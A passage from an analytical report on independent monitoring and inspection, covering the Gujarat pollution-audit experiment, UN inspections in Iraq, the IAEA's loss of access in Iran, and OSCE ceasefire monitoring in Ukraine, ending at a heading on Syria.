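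Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors.

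The safeguards didn't work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Even the auditors and the plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules, and the other 240 kept the usual system. The new rules made four changes:

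- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not which measurements the colleges would repeat.
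- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Honest errors would not cluster just below the limit, so the auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

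The table gives the results for all the pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False-compliance rate (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Most that a reported pass could be worth (chance that it was true) | 66% | 92% |

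The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, which made a pass more informative to the regulator (last row). Under the usual system, 56% of readings were really within the limit, and a pass could raise the probability that a particular reading was within it to at most 66%. Under the new rules, a pass could raise that probability from 62% to as much as 92%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The change in incentives therefore altered how the same firms behaved, and the improvement didn't come simply from giving the work to more honest firms.

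Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the result. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

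The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator's penalties help explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. In the deterrence model, better auditing raised the regulator's chance of learning of a violation, but only the worst polluters faced a large enough penalty to change their behaviour.

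### What the experiment can't show

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them had an effect. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could choose their auditors, for example, an auditor paid from a central fund would still have reason to be lenient in order to win more work.

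Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks helped too. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the usual system after a recent back-check there, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

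Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Firms that worked in both groups had the extra income but still gave more lenient reports under the usual system. Higher pay gives auditors more to lose if checks catch them, but without checks they could just keep the extra money.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. In each year, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit, a problem that better auditors can't solve. The researchers estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

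### Whether the inspected party should pay

There are good reasons to charge the party under inspection. That party creates the need for the inspection, and its fees can give the inspector a steady income when donors or taxpayers won't. It may also choose an inspector who already understands its business, which saves time in complex work such as financial auditing. A valuable reputation can keep some auditors honest, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat.

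The case against letting clients choose, pay and dismiss their inspectors is that they can shop for a favourable report. Honest inspectors then lose work to lenient ones, who can also charge less because they skip the measurements. Outsiders have reason to doubt even an honest report, since they can't easily tell which kind of inspector wrote it. The same concern applies to the funding of outside evaluators of AI companies.

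Much of the danger comes from the client controlling the money, rather than supplying it. A regulator could collect a compulsory fee from every plant, put it in a common fund and assign the inspectors itself. The plants would still pay for the inspections, but no plant could reward a lenient inspector. The experiment didn't test this exact arrangement, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. If inspections require specialised knowledge, assignments could last several years to give inspectors time to learn the client's business.

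Rivals in a ceasefire could similarly pay equal shares into a fund that an outsider controls. They should pay in advance, because otherwise either could halt the mission by withholding a payment. A rebel group may be too poor to contribute, in which case outside funding is more practical.

Back-checks could also work for ceasefire monitors when the evidence lasts. A second team could recount stored weapons or revisit a sample of abandoned positions. A report about who fired first would be much harder to check. Bonuses for accuracy would be risky when nobody can establish the right answer, because monitors might earn more by agreeing with the second team than by reporting what they saw.

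## Gathering evidence without serving one side's intelligence

An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns where the guards stand, how the tunnels connect and which radios the officers carry, all of which would help someone planning to bomb the base. The monitor can't avoid this by seeing less, because then a clean report would reassure nobody. It also needs tips, because a government that hides weapons leaves them off its declarations. The outsiders best able to find those weapons are usually other governments with satellites and informants, which may be enemies of the government being inspected.

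If a monitor helps one side's spies, or seems to, a refusal to admit inspectors becomes weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose again, using invented figures, that outsiders see a 20% chance that a party is cheating, and that a cheat would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an honest party would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises suspicion to 69%. If honest parties fear that inspections will guide an attack and refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises suspicion only to 24%. Using inspectors for espionage therefore gives cheats a plausible excuse for refusing them, because honest parties also have a reason to refuse.

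### What UNSCOM found in Iraq, and whose help it needed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. It gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. Iraq had to declare what it had, and the Council kept sanctions on Iraqi oil exports to press it to comply.

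UNSCOM's teams visited declared sites, arrived at others with little or no warning, questioned scientists and left cameras running in factories. They supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 38,000 chemical munitions. For four years Iraq denied having produced biological weapons. Inspectors then found that it had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, Iraq also admitted putting them into weapons.

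The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, credits UNSCOM and the IAEA with uncovering programmes well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected. Tips from those agencies alone would not have been enough to reveal the programmes' full extent.

UNSCOM still depended heavily on governments. Few people know how to build a missile or a biological weapon, and most of them work for a state, so many of UNSCOM's experts were on loan from governments. Its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was one of them, on loan from the US State Department, as he recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). The United States also flew U-2 spy planes for it. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) described UNSCOM as an international intelligence service, the first of its kind and perhaps the last.

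### How American intelligence used the inspectors

The Iraqi security forces that protected Saddam also helped hide weapons documents and equipment. By recording their radio messages during a surprise inspection, UNSCOM could learn what they were moving and where. But it couldn't do this without also collecting information that could help an enemy find Saddam.

In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried ordinary commercial equipment that picked up the coded messages. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, report that the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM relied on the three governments, all hostile to Iraq, to interpret the messages, and had little control over how else those governments used them.

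The United States took over UNSCOM's intelligence work in 1998. According to Scott Ritter, a former chief inspector whose account appears in The Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, the US then allowed only people with American security clearances to do that work. That would have made it hard for most UNSCOM staff to check what the equipment was collecting.

UNSCOM had agreed to listen to the radios, but it apparently did not know about a separate operation that used its cameras. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from monitored Iraqi sites to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, an *Arms Control Today* article that summarises a *Washington Post* investigation.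 In that investigation, published on 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported that the spying lasted three years and that UNSCOM neither authorised it nor benefited from it.

The purpose of the eavesdropping remains disputed. In January, Gellman (1999) had reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. American officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam and called the intelligence a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). After the March report, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but wouldn't comment on whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

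Much of the evidence comes from officials the newspapers didn't name, and it is unclear whether the recordings helped anyone choose bombing targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security forces whose radios UNSCOM had recorded. That overlap suggests the recordings may have been used but doesn't prove it, since both countries had other sources.

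### Iraq's grievance and its excuse

Iraq had a legitimate grievance. It had agreed to inspections for banned weapons, but a hostile government used them to eavesdrop on Iraq's army and its president's guards with hidden antennas. No reasonable reading of the inspectors' mandate allowed this.

But the eavesdropping began in 1996, so it can't explain Iraq's first five years of obstruction. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots in June 1991 to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying nuclear equipment, and Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. UNSCOM started listening partly because Iraq was hiding things. By late 1997 Iraq's accusation of spying was partly true, but Iraq then expelled every American on the inspection teams, whatever their work.

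Iraq's refusals also misled outsiders. American-led teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, so some of the places Iraq had closed to inspectors in the late 1990s probably contained military secrets, old documents or nothing of interest.

A party with a record of lying may be doubted even when its complaint is true. According to the media watchdog FAIR, by 2002 American newspapers that had reported the spying as fact were describing it as only an Iraqi accusation.

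### What UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing of December 1998 and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Hans Blix, a former director general of the IAEA. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, a UN panel had already suggested that inspectors be international civil servants, receive intelligence without giving any back, and limit their public comments to facts.

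UNMOVIC's staff worked for the United Nations instead of their home governments, according to the UN fact sheet *UNMOVIC*. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for them, but the UN controlled the money. UNMOVIC took over most of the training from governments and added lessons on Iraqi culture, history and politics, according to the Arms Control Association. Blix promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to UNMOVIC.

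As the inspectors arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, Blix said he couldn't rule out spies on his team but would order any spy to leave, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

The reforms didn't stop the accusations either. In January 2003 Saddam accused the new inspectors of intelligence work. Iraq generally gave them faster access than it had given UNSCOM in its last years, but American troops were gathering in the region, which could easily explain the difference. UNMOVIC left after less than four months because of the coming invasion, too soon to tell whether its reforms could have earned lasting trust.

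### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. A safeguards agreement lets the IAEA check that Iran's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspections, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, took place almost daily until June 2025. Inspectors measured, among other things, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% suitable for weapons.

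Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, gave its board a critical report for its June 2025 meeting. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, citing its repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and later withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. Grossi gave this chronology in a report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

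In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, and inspectors returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked, according to a November statement by the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

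New American and Israeli attacks halted the agency's work again on 28 February 2026. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium under the agency's supervision as part of a final agreement. Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

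The table gives the position in November 2026, mostly from Grossi's report and press accounts of it.

| Material or site | What the agency could establish |
|---|---|
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Neither its location nor its condition |
| 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment | Not its location |
| Bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | No access since June 2025 |
| A new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
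| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected in September and October 2026 |

Iran had also closed facilities that the attacks hadn't damaged, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material they last measured. Once that record is broken, they have to find and measure the uranium again. If they find less than 440.9 kg, they must work out whether the bombs buried or scattered the rest, or whether someone took it. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November, the uranium had gone unchecked for 17 months.

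None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, but that this doesn't mean Iran has one. His report said only that the agency couldn't rule out diversion. Blix made a similar distinction after the invasion of Iraq, when he told Arms Control Today that weapons "unaccounted for" were weapons that might have existed. By October 2026, satellite pictures of Iran had shown no attempt to rebuild the bombed plants. They had also shown regular traffic in February around the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they don't show what is inside.

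### Iran's case and the agency's reply

Iranian officials accuse the agency of giving attackers both a pretext and information. On the pretext, The Business Times notes that attacks followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. The timing looks especially bad in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran the day after the board passed its resolution, though Israel could not have prepared such a large operation overnight. The resolution may have made the attack easier to defend in public, but that doesn't mean Grossi's staff slanted their findings to help.

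In early November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the more direct accusation that Grossi had passed information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). American officials eventually confirmed part of the accusation against UNSCOM, but there has been no comparable confirmation of Iran's accusation against Grossi.

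Iran's worry about future inspections is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if inspectors are honest. In November 2025 Tehran said the inspections were meant to discover how much damage the bombs had done, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس*. An accurate inspection of a bombed plant would reveal what had survived. The board's resolution that month also asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including where Iran kept it. The United States, which had bombed Iran, belongs to the board. If the agency provided those reports, it would tell the US government where to find Iran's most valuable remaining material.

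This concern sharpened in November 2026, when the United States offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, according to The Standard's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' $20mn reward for nuclear info* (2026). Iran argued that the money could tempt the agency's inspectors to spy. Araghchi asked Grossi to keep inspection data from intelligence agencies, according to UA.News' *Iran urges UN, IAEA to condemn US $20m reward offer*. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

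Iran also criticizes the agency for holding it responsible for a gap that the bombing caused. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, complained of the agency's "deadly silence" over the attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He contrasted this with the resolutions that condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. The complaint applies more to the board than to Grossi, who has repeatedly said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Grossi repeated this in a letter to Iran on 4 November, according to Al-Manar's *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées entre Téhéran et Grossi* (2026).

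The agency has replied mainly with legal and practical arguments. Grossi maintains that neither side can suspend the safeguards agreement, even after an attack. He says his inspectors are ready to return at short notice and would take Iran's safety and security concerns into account, and he has proposed returning to the Cairo arrangements gradually. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access.

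Iran's restrictions go further than its best argument justifies. The danger of revealing bomb damage doesn't explain why Iran has closed undamaged facilities to inspectors, although it may fear attacks on those too. Iran also ended the Cairo agreement after a hostile vote, though no one had shown that inspectors leaked secrets, and it seems to be using access as a bargaining tool. A state that had moved uranium to a secret site would have good reason to make the same arguments, and outsiders can't tell from the refusals whether Iran has done so.

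In late November 2026 Iran still said it intended to resume full inspections when conditions allowed. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that Iran had asked in August for an agreed protocol for inspecting sites damaged in war. Najafi told the IAEA's board that Iran would consider each request separately and reconsider which inspectors it admitted, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Eslami said on 29 November that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks.

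The agency could negotiate a protocol, and its board could condemn the attacks, but only the United States and Israel could end the hostilities and give convincing guarantees against further attacks. Iran, Russia and China wanted those as well, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

### Taking tips without becoming a tool

Blix's rule that tips go only from governments to inspectors stops a monitor from trading its findings for intelligence, but a government can still learn from the tips it sends. Suppose an intelligence service tells inspectors to search a particular warehouse and then watches by satellite. If trucks rush away from another building when the inspectors arrive, the service has learned something without receiving any documents from them. Inspectors can make this harder by mixing suggested sites with sites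 of their own choosing, but the extra visits take staff and time.

The supplier also decides which tips to send. A government that wants to embarrass its rival can pass on every suspicion about it and withhold evidence that would clear it. An honest monitor that follows these tips will report real violations by one side and miss those by the other.

A monitor can protect itself from false tips by checking them independently. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. This finding went against the interests of the government that had supplied the documents, so it was good evidence of the agency's independence.

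A tip is harder to corroborate when the supplier won't say where it came from. Two governments may seem to confirm each other when both rely on the same informant. American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq rested largely on one Iraqi in Germany, whose story turned out to be false. A monitor should therefore look for physical evidence of its own before it counts a second tip as confirmation. This may be impossible if the party under suspicion controls access to the site.

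### Keeping control of equipment, samples and staff

UNSCOM's cameras show why a monitor needs to control its equipment. The inspected party wants to know that a camera or sensor isn't secretly transmitting other information, and the monitor wants to know that nobody has tampered with its readings. One solution is for the monitor to bring two identical devices, let the inspected party choose one at random to take apart, and install the other. If only one device contains a hidden transmitter, the inspected party has a 50% chance of finding it. With ten devices, nine of which it can take apart, the chance rises to 90%. But the inspected party might still miss a transmitter inside a complex chip when it takes the device apart.

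The IAEA's inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust, and the agency sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries. The codes make it harder for a laboratory to learn which plant the dust came from or tailor its result. The codes help less when the result itself identifies the plant, as an unusual mixture of uranium isotopes might.

Leaving data with the inspected party protects its secrets but lets it withhold evidence. Under an arrangement from February 2021, the IAEA's cameras kept recording at some Iranian facilities while Iran held the recordings, which it would hand over if talks on sanctions succeeded. The talks failed, Iran removed cameras in June 2022, and the agency never got the full record it needed to reconstruct what had happened. A trusted outsider could hold such data instead, but rivals who can't agree on an inspector may also disagree about who that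 outsider should be.

Even staff who work directly for the monitor, as UNMOVIC's did, may feel loyal to their home government or hope to work for it later. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but this hasn't reassured Iran. States can object to individual inspectors under their safeguards agreements, which gives them some protection against suspected spies but also lets them remove the most capable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Grossi protested that this seriously harmed the agency's work.

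### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive site under rules that allow the inspected state to hide things they don't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member requests an inspection of another, the inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to search rather than all of them.

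Inspectors who can see only part of a site can still detect some violations by choosing at random where to look. Suppose a site has 50 rooms and inspectors may enter any 10. They have a 20% chance of finding a violation confined to one room, and about a 69% chance if it is spread across five. Sampling therefore works well against large programmes but badly against a single hidden store. These odds hold only if the host can't move things after the inspectors choose.

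A state may cover a machine during an inspection to protect a trade secret or to hide a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that withholds full access to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. Inspectors then have to judge whether the alternative would reveal a violation, and they may lose access altogether if they demand too much. Outside evaluators of AI companies face a similar judgement when a company wants to protect its models.

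In Iran, rules about what inspectors may see wouldn't be enough, because much of the danger comes from what the agency reports to its board. The agency could verify the uranium and report the quantity without the location. That would give an attacker less help, and governments that trust the inspectors would still learn whether any was missing. But governments that don't trust them would have less to check, and the board would have to drop its request for locations. Some danger would also remain, because inspectors would have to visit the stock repeatedly to verify it, and anyone watching by satellite could follow their cars.

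## Reporting violations and saying who committed them

After gathering evidence, a monitor must decide who will read its report, whether to name the party at fault, and how long to wait before sending it. These choices affect whether the report deters further violations, whether the monitor keeps its access, and whether each side thinks it has been treated fairly. A choice that helps with one of these goals often harms another.

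### Publishing, counting and timing

Publishing a violation makes the consequences worse for the party responsible, because foreign governments, donors and voters can react to it. But it also gives the accused party a reason to fight the finding. A commander who hears in private that a gun is in the wrong place can move it back without admitting anything, but if he reads about it in a newspaper, he may feel he has to defend putting it there, and he may turn the next patrol away.

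Private reports protect the monitor's access better than public ones, but they bring little outside pressure, and each side may suspect the monitor of covering up for the other. Publishing only part of a report also causes suspicion, because readers can't tell what is missing, as with redacted reports on AI companies. One compromise is to warn the party privately and publish if it hasn't corrected the violation by a fixed deadline. This suits violations that can be reversed, such as placing a gun where the agreement forbids it, better than it suits a massacre, and it looks fair only if both sides get the same deadline.

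Counting incidents takes less judgement than naming culprits. A monitor can count explosions by listening, but it needs much more evidence to say who fired. Counts also give neither side much reason to expel the monitor. But outsiders can't penalise the right party if they don't know who committed the violations, and the guilty party can blame its rival for all of them.

Even accurate counts can mislead when access is unequal. Suppose two armies each fire 100 shells. Monitors move freely on one army's territory and detect 80 of its shells, but the other army blocks the roads, so they detect only 40 of its. The army that cooperated appears to have fired twice as many shells as the other. A mission that publishes counts for each side therefore has to say how much of each side's territory it could see.

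A fast report can stop a party from retaliating over a rumour, but a slower one is more likely to be right, and a monitor that withdraws a false accusation may not win back the trust it lost. Monitors can get some of both benefits by quickly reporting undisputed facts, such as where a shell landed and whom it hurt, and leaving blame for a later report. That later report may never appear, especially if the parties sit on the body that has to approve it.

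### What the parties can learn from a report

Parties learn about the monitor, as well as about each other, from its reports. Verjee (2024) examined the reports of the OSCE's Kosovo mission of 1998–99 and of three successive missions in South Sudan. The Kosovo mission issued at least 91 daily reports and never made them public. The monitors in South Sudan also kept their reports private at first.

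In some reports, monitors gave a party a clear way to comply. In January 1999 the Kosovo mission arranged the release of eight Yugoslav soldiers captured by the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a rebel group. It then told the Yugoslav army that it expected the extra troops in the area to return to barracks, although the ceasefire terms didn't explicitly require this. The mission's agreement with Yugoslavia didn't mention access to prisons either, but after both sides' prisons became an issue, the mission asked in its reports for access to all of them. In February it got into one run by the KLA.

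Other reports may have shown the parties what they could get away with. In October 2022, monitors in South Sudan were unable to enter a camp for assembled troops at Wunaliet. They reported that they had last visited 20 months earlier and that nobody had answered their letter of complaint. Any commander who read the report could infer that the monitors rarely came and that little happened to those who kept them out.

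Parties can learn just as much about monitors from what they leave out of their reports. Armed groups in South Sudan widely used child soldiers, but the monitors didn't report on this until September 2014, about nine months into the war, and then not again for nearly six months. A commander could conclude that the monitors either couldn't detect the use of child soldiers or didn't much care about it.

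The parties also have an interest in how monitors describe events. The Kosovo mission's report for 2 and 3 January 1999 linked individual murders to wider public unease. The next day's report described Kosovo as calm, although killings continued. In South Sudan, monitors blamed sexual violence on a lack of discipline, while researchers have argued that commanders used it deliberately. The monitors' explanation implies that commanders were careless, when they may have ordered the violence.

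Verjee's examples show what a party could have learned from the reports, but they are weaker evidence that any party acted on it. A mission could respond by leaving patrol details out of its reports. But readers cannot judge the value of a report of no violations unless they know how much the monitors saw.

### Counting violations in Ukraine

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine counted violations on a far larger scale. The OSCE has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. All 57 agreed to the mission on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea. According to *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's history of the mission's first five years, the talks stalled several times, and foreign ministers and even heads of state had to intervene. The members disagreed about where the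 monitors could operate, and ambiguous wording helped them reach a deal.

The first monitors arrived within 24 hours, before the war in eastern Ukraine had begun. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 then gave them the much harder job of monitoring a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025), in *Presence without Power*, explain that the OSCE never updated the mandate to match, largely because officials feared that its 57 states wouldn't agree on a new one. The agreements also didn't define a ceasefire violation or the exact line between the two sides, so monitors had to check whether guns had moved back far enough without an agreed line to measure from.

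After five years the mission had about 1,400 members, roughly 800 of them monitors. They patrolled by car and used drones, fixed cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors. In both 2020 and 2021 the cameras recorded as much as a third of all violations. Fighters, particularly the Russian-backed forces in Donetsk and Luhansk, jammed the drones and destroyed cameras.

Between 2016 and 2021 the mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations, or nearly 700 a day. It counted individual explosions and bursts of gunfire, so a single artillery exchange could add hundreds to the total, and a shell that landed in an empty field counted as much as one that hit a school. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher object that counting every violation reveals little about how significant each one is.

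The mandate in principle covered all of Ukraine, but the mission couldn't enter Crimea, and the separatist forces often obstructed its patrols on their side of the line. The second Minsk agreement also dropped a provision for monitoring the Russia-Ukraine border, where Kyiv had lost control of about 400 kilometres. Satellite images showed some of the troops and weapons crossing it, but certainly not all. The monitors therefore saw the Ukrainian side of the war much better than the other side. Governments added their own restrictions after a mission paramedic died in April 2017, and some recalled their monitors from dangerous areas during patrols.

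Each side accused the mission of helping the other. Member states supplied the staff, so the monitors included Russians, whom many people suspected of spying. Some of the former officials whom Friedrich and Mackiewicz interviewed suggested that monitors of other nationalities also passed information to Moscow or the separatists. Russia alleged that the mission's Ukrainian employees gave sensitive information to Ukraine's army. Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommend that a party to a conflict should never contribute staff to the mission monitoring it.

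### Whether the mission should have named the culprits

The mission established facts about violations but did not formally assign responsibility for them, though readers could sometimes infer who was responsible. On 24 January 2015, rockets killed about 30 people in Ukrainian-controlled Mariupol. Monitors examined the craters and quickly reported that the rockets had come from the north-east and east, from areas held by the Donetsk separatists. They did not say who had given the order, but few readers could have doubted which side had fired.

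Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, argues that the inability to attribute violations and the failure to act on them substantially weakened the monitoring. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, attribution could above all have put some pressure on Russia. Violation totals without attribution did little to contradict Russia, which denied that it was fighting in Ukraine at all and repeatedly brought up individual Ukrainian violations, even in phone calls between heads of state.

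The main reply is that the mission would have lost access if it had named culprits. The separatists could have closed more roads, and Russia could have refused to renew the mandate. Besides counting violations, the mission used its access to negotiate local truces, called "windows of silence", so that engineers could repair water and power lines near the front. *Localized Ceasefires*, a paper on these truces, describes them as critical for humanitarian access and repairs. Monitors also often could not have been sure whom to blame, since they heard many explosions without seeing who had fired.

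The deterrence model from earlier in the report can show when attribution is worth this cost. Let *a* be the chance that a report makes clear who was responsible. Monitoring then deters a violation when

*dhaC* > *G*

Suppose the monitor is wholly honest, so *h* is 1, and a party gains 10 by cheating. The figures in the table are invented.

| Policy | Chance of detection | Chance that the culprit is clear | Expected penalty if outsiders impose 50 | Expected penalty if outsiders impose 5 |
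|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution, full access | 80% | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Attribution, half the access lost | 40% | 70% | 14 | 1.4 |
| Attribution, most access lost | 10% | 70% | 3.5 | 0.35 |

Naming the violator deters cheating only in the middle row, and only if outsiders impose the larger penalty. If they impose the smaller one, the mission loses access without deterring cheating.

Ukraine was probably closer to the case with the small penalty. The EU had imposed economic sanctions on Russia and linked them to the Minsk agreements, but the agreements attached no penalty to particular violations. A former member of the mission told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of violations didn't matter without political follow-up. Governments responded to the problem partly by sending more monitors, which let them feel they were acting.

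The argument about access also has limits, because the mission already had poor access to the areas where attribution mattered most and so had less to lose there. After its report on Mariupol, it kept working on the separatist side for seven more years. This is only one case, but it suggests that the mission could have regularly published where fire came from, when the evidence was good, without losing all its access. Russia might have been less tolerant if the monitors had done this every week.

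The mission's last report before Russia's full-scale invasion covered 23 February 2022. It recorded hundreds of violations, and one of the mission's drones encountered interference attributed to jamming, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine*. The OSCE evacuated its foreign staff when the invasion began, but many Ukrainian employees stayed. One died when Russian forces shelled Kharkiv, and Russia detained several others in territory it occupied, accusing them of passing information to Ukraine.

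On 31 March 2022 Russia refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine. Because extensions required consensus, this was enough to end the mission, and the OSCE announced in late April that the mission would close. The invasion had already stopped the monitors' work, so a different voting rule would have made little difference by then. The rule may have mattered more in earlier years, when the monitors knew that the country they had most reason to blame could end their mandate at the next renewal.

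### Naming those who used chemical weapons in Syria

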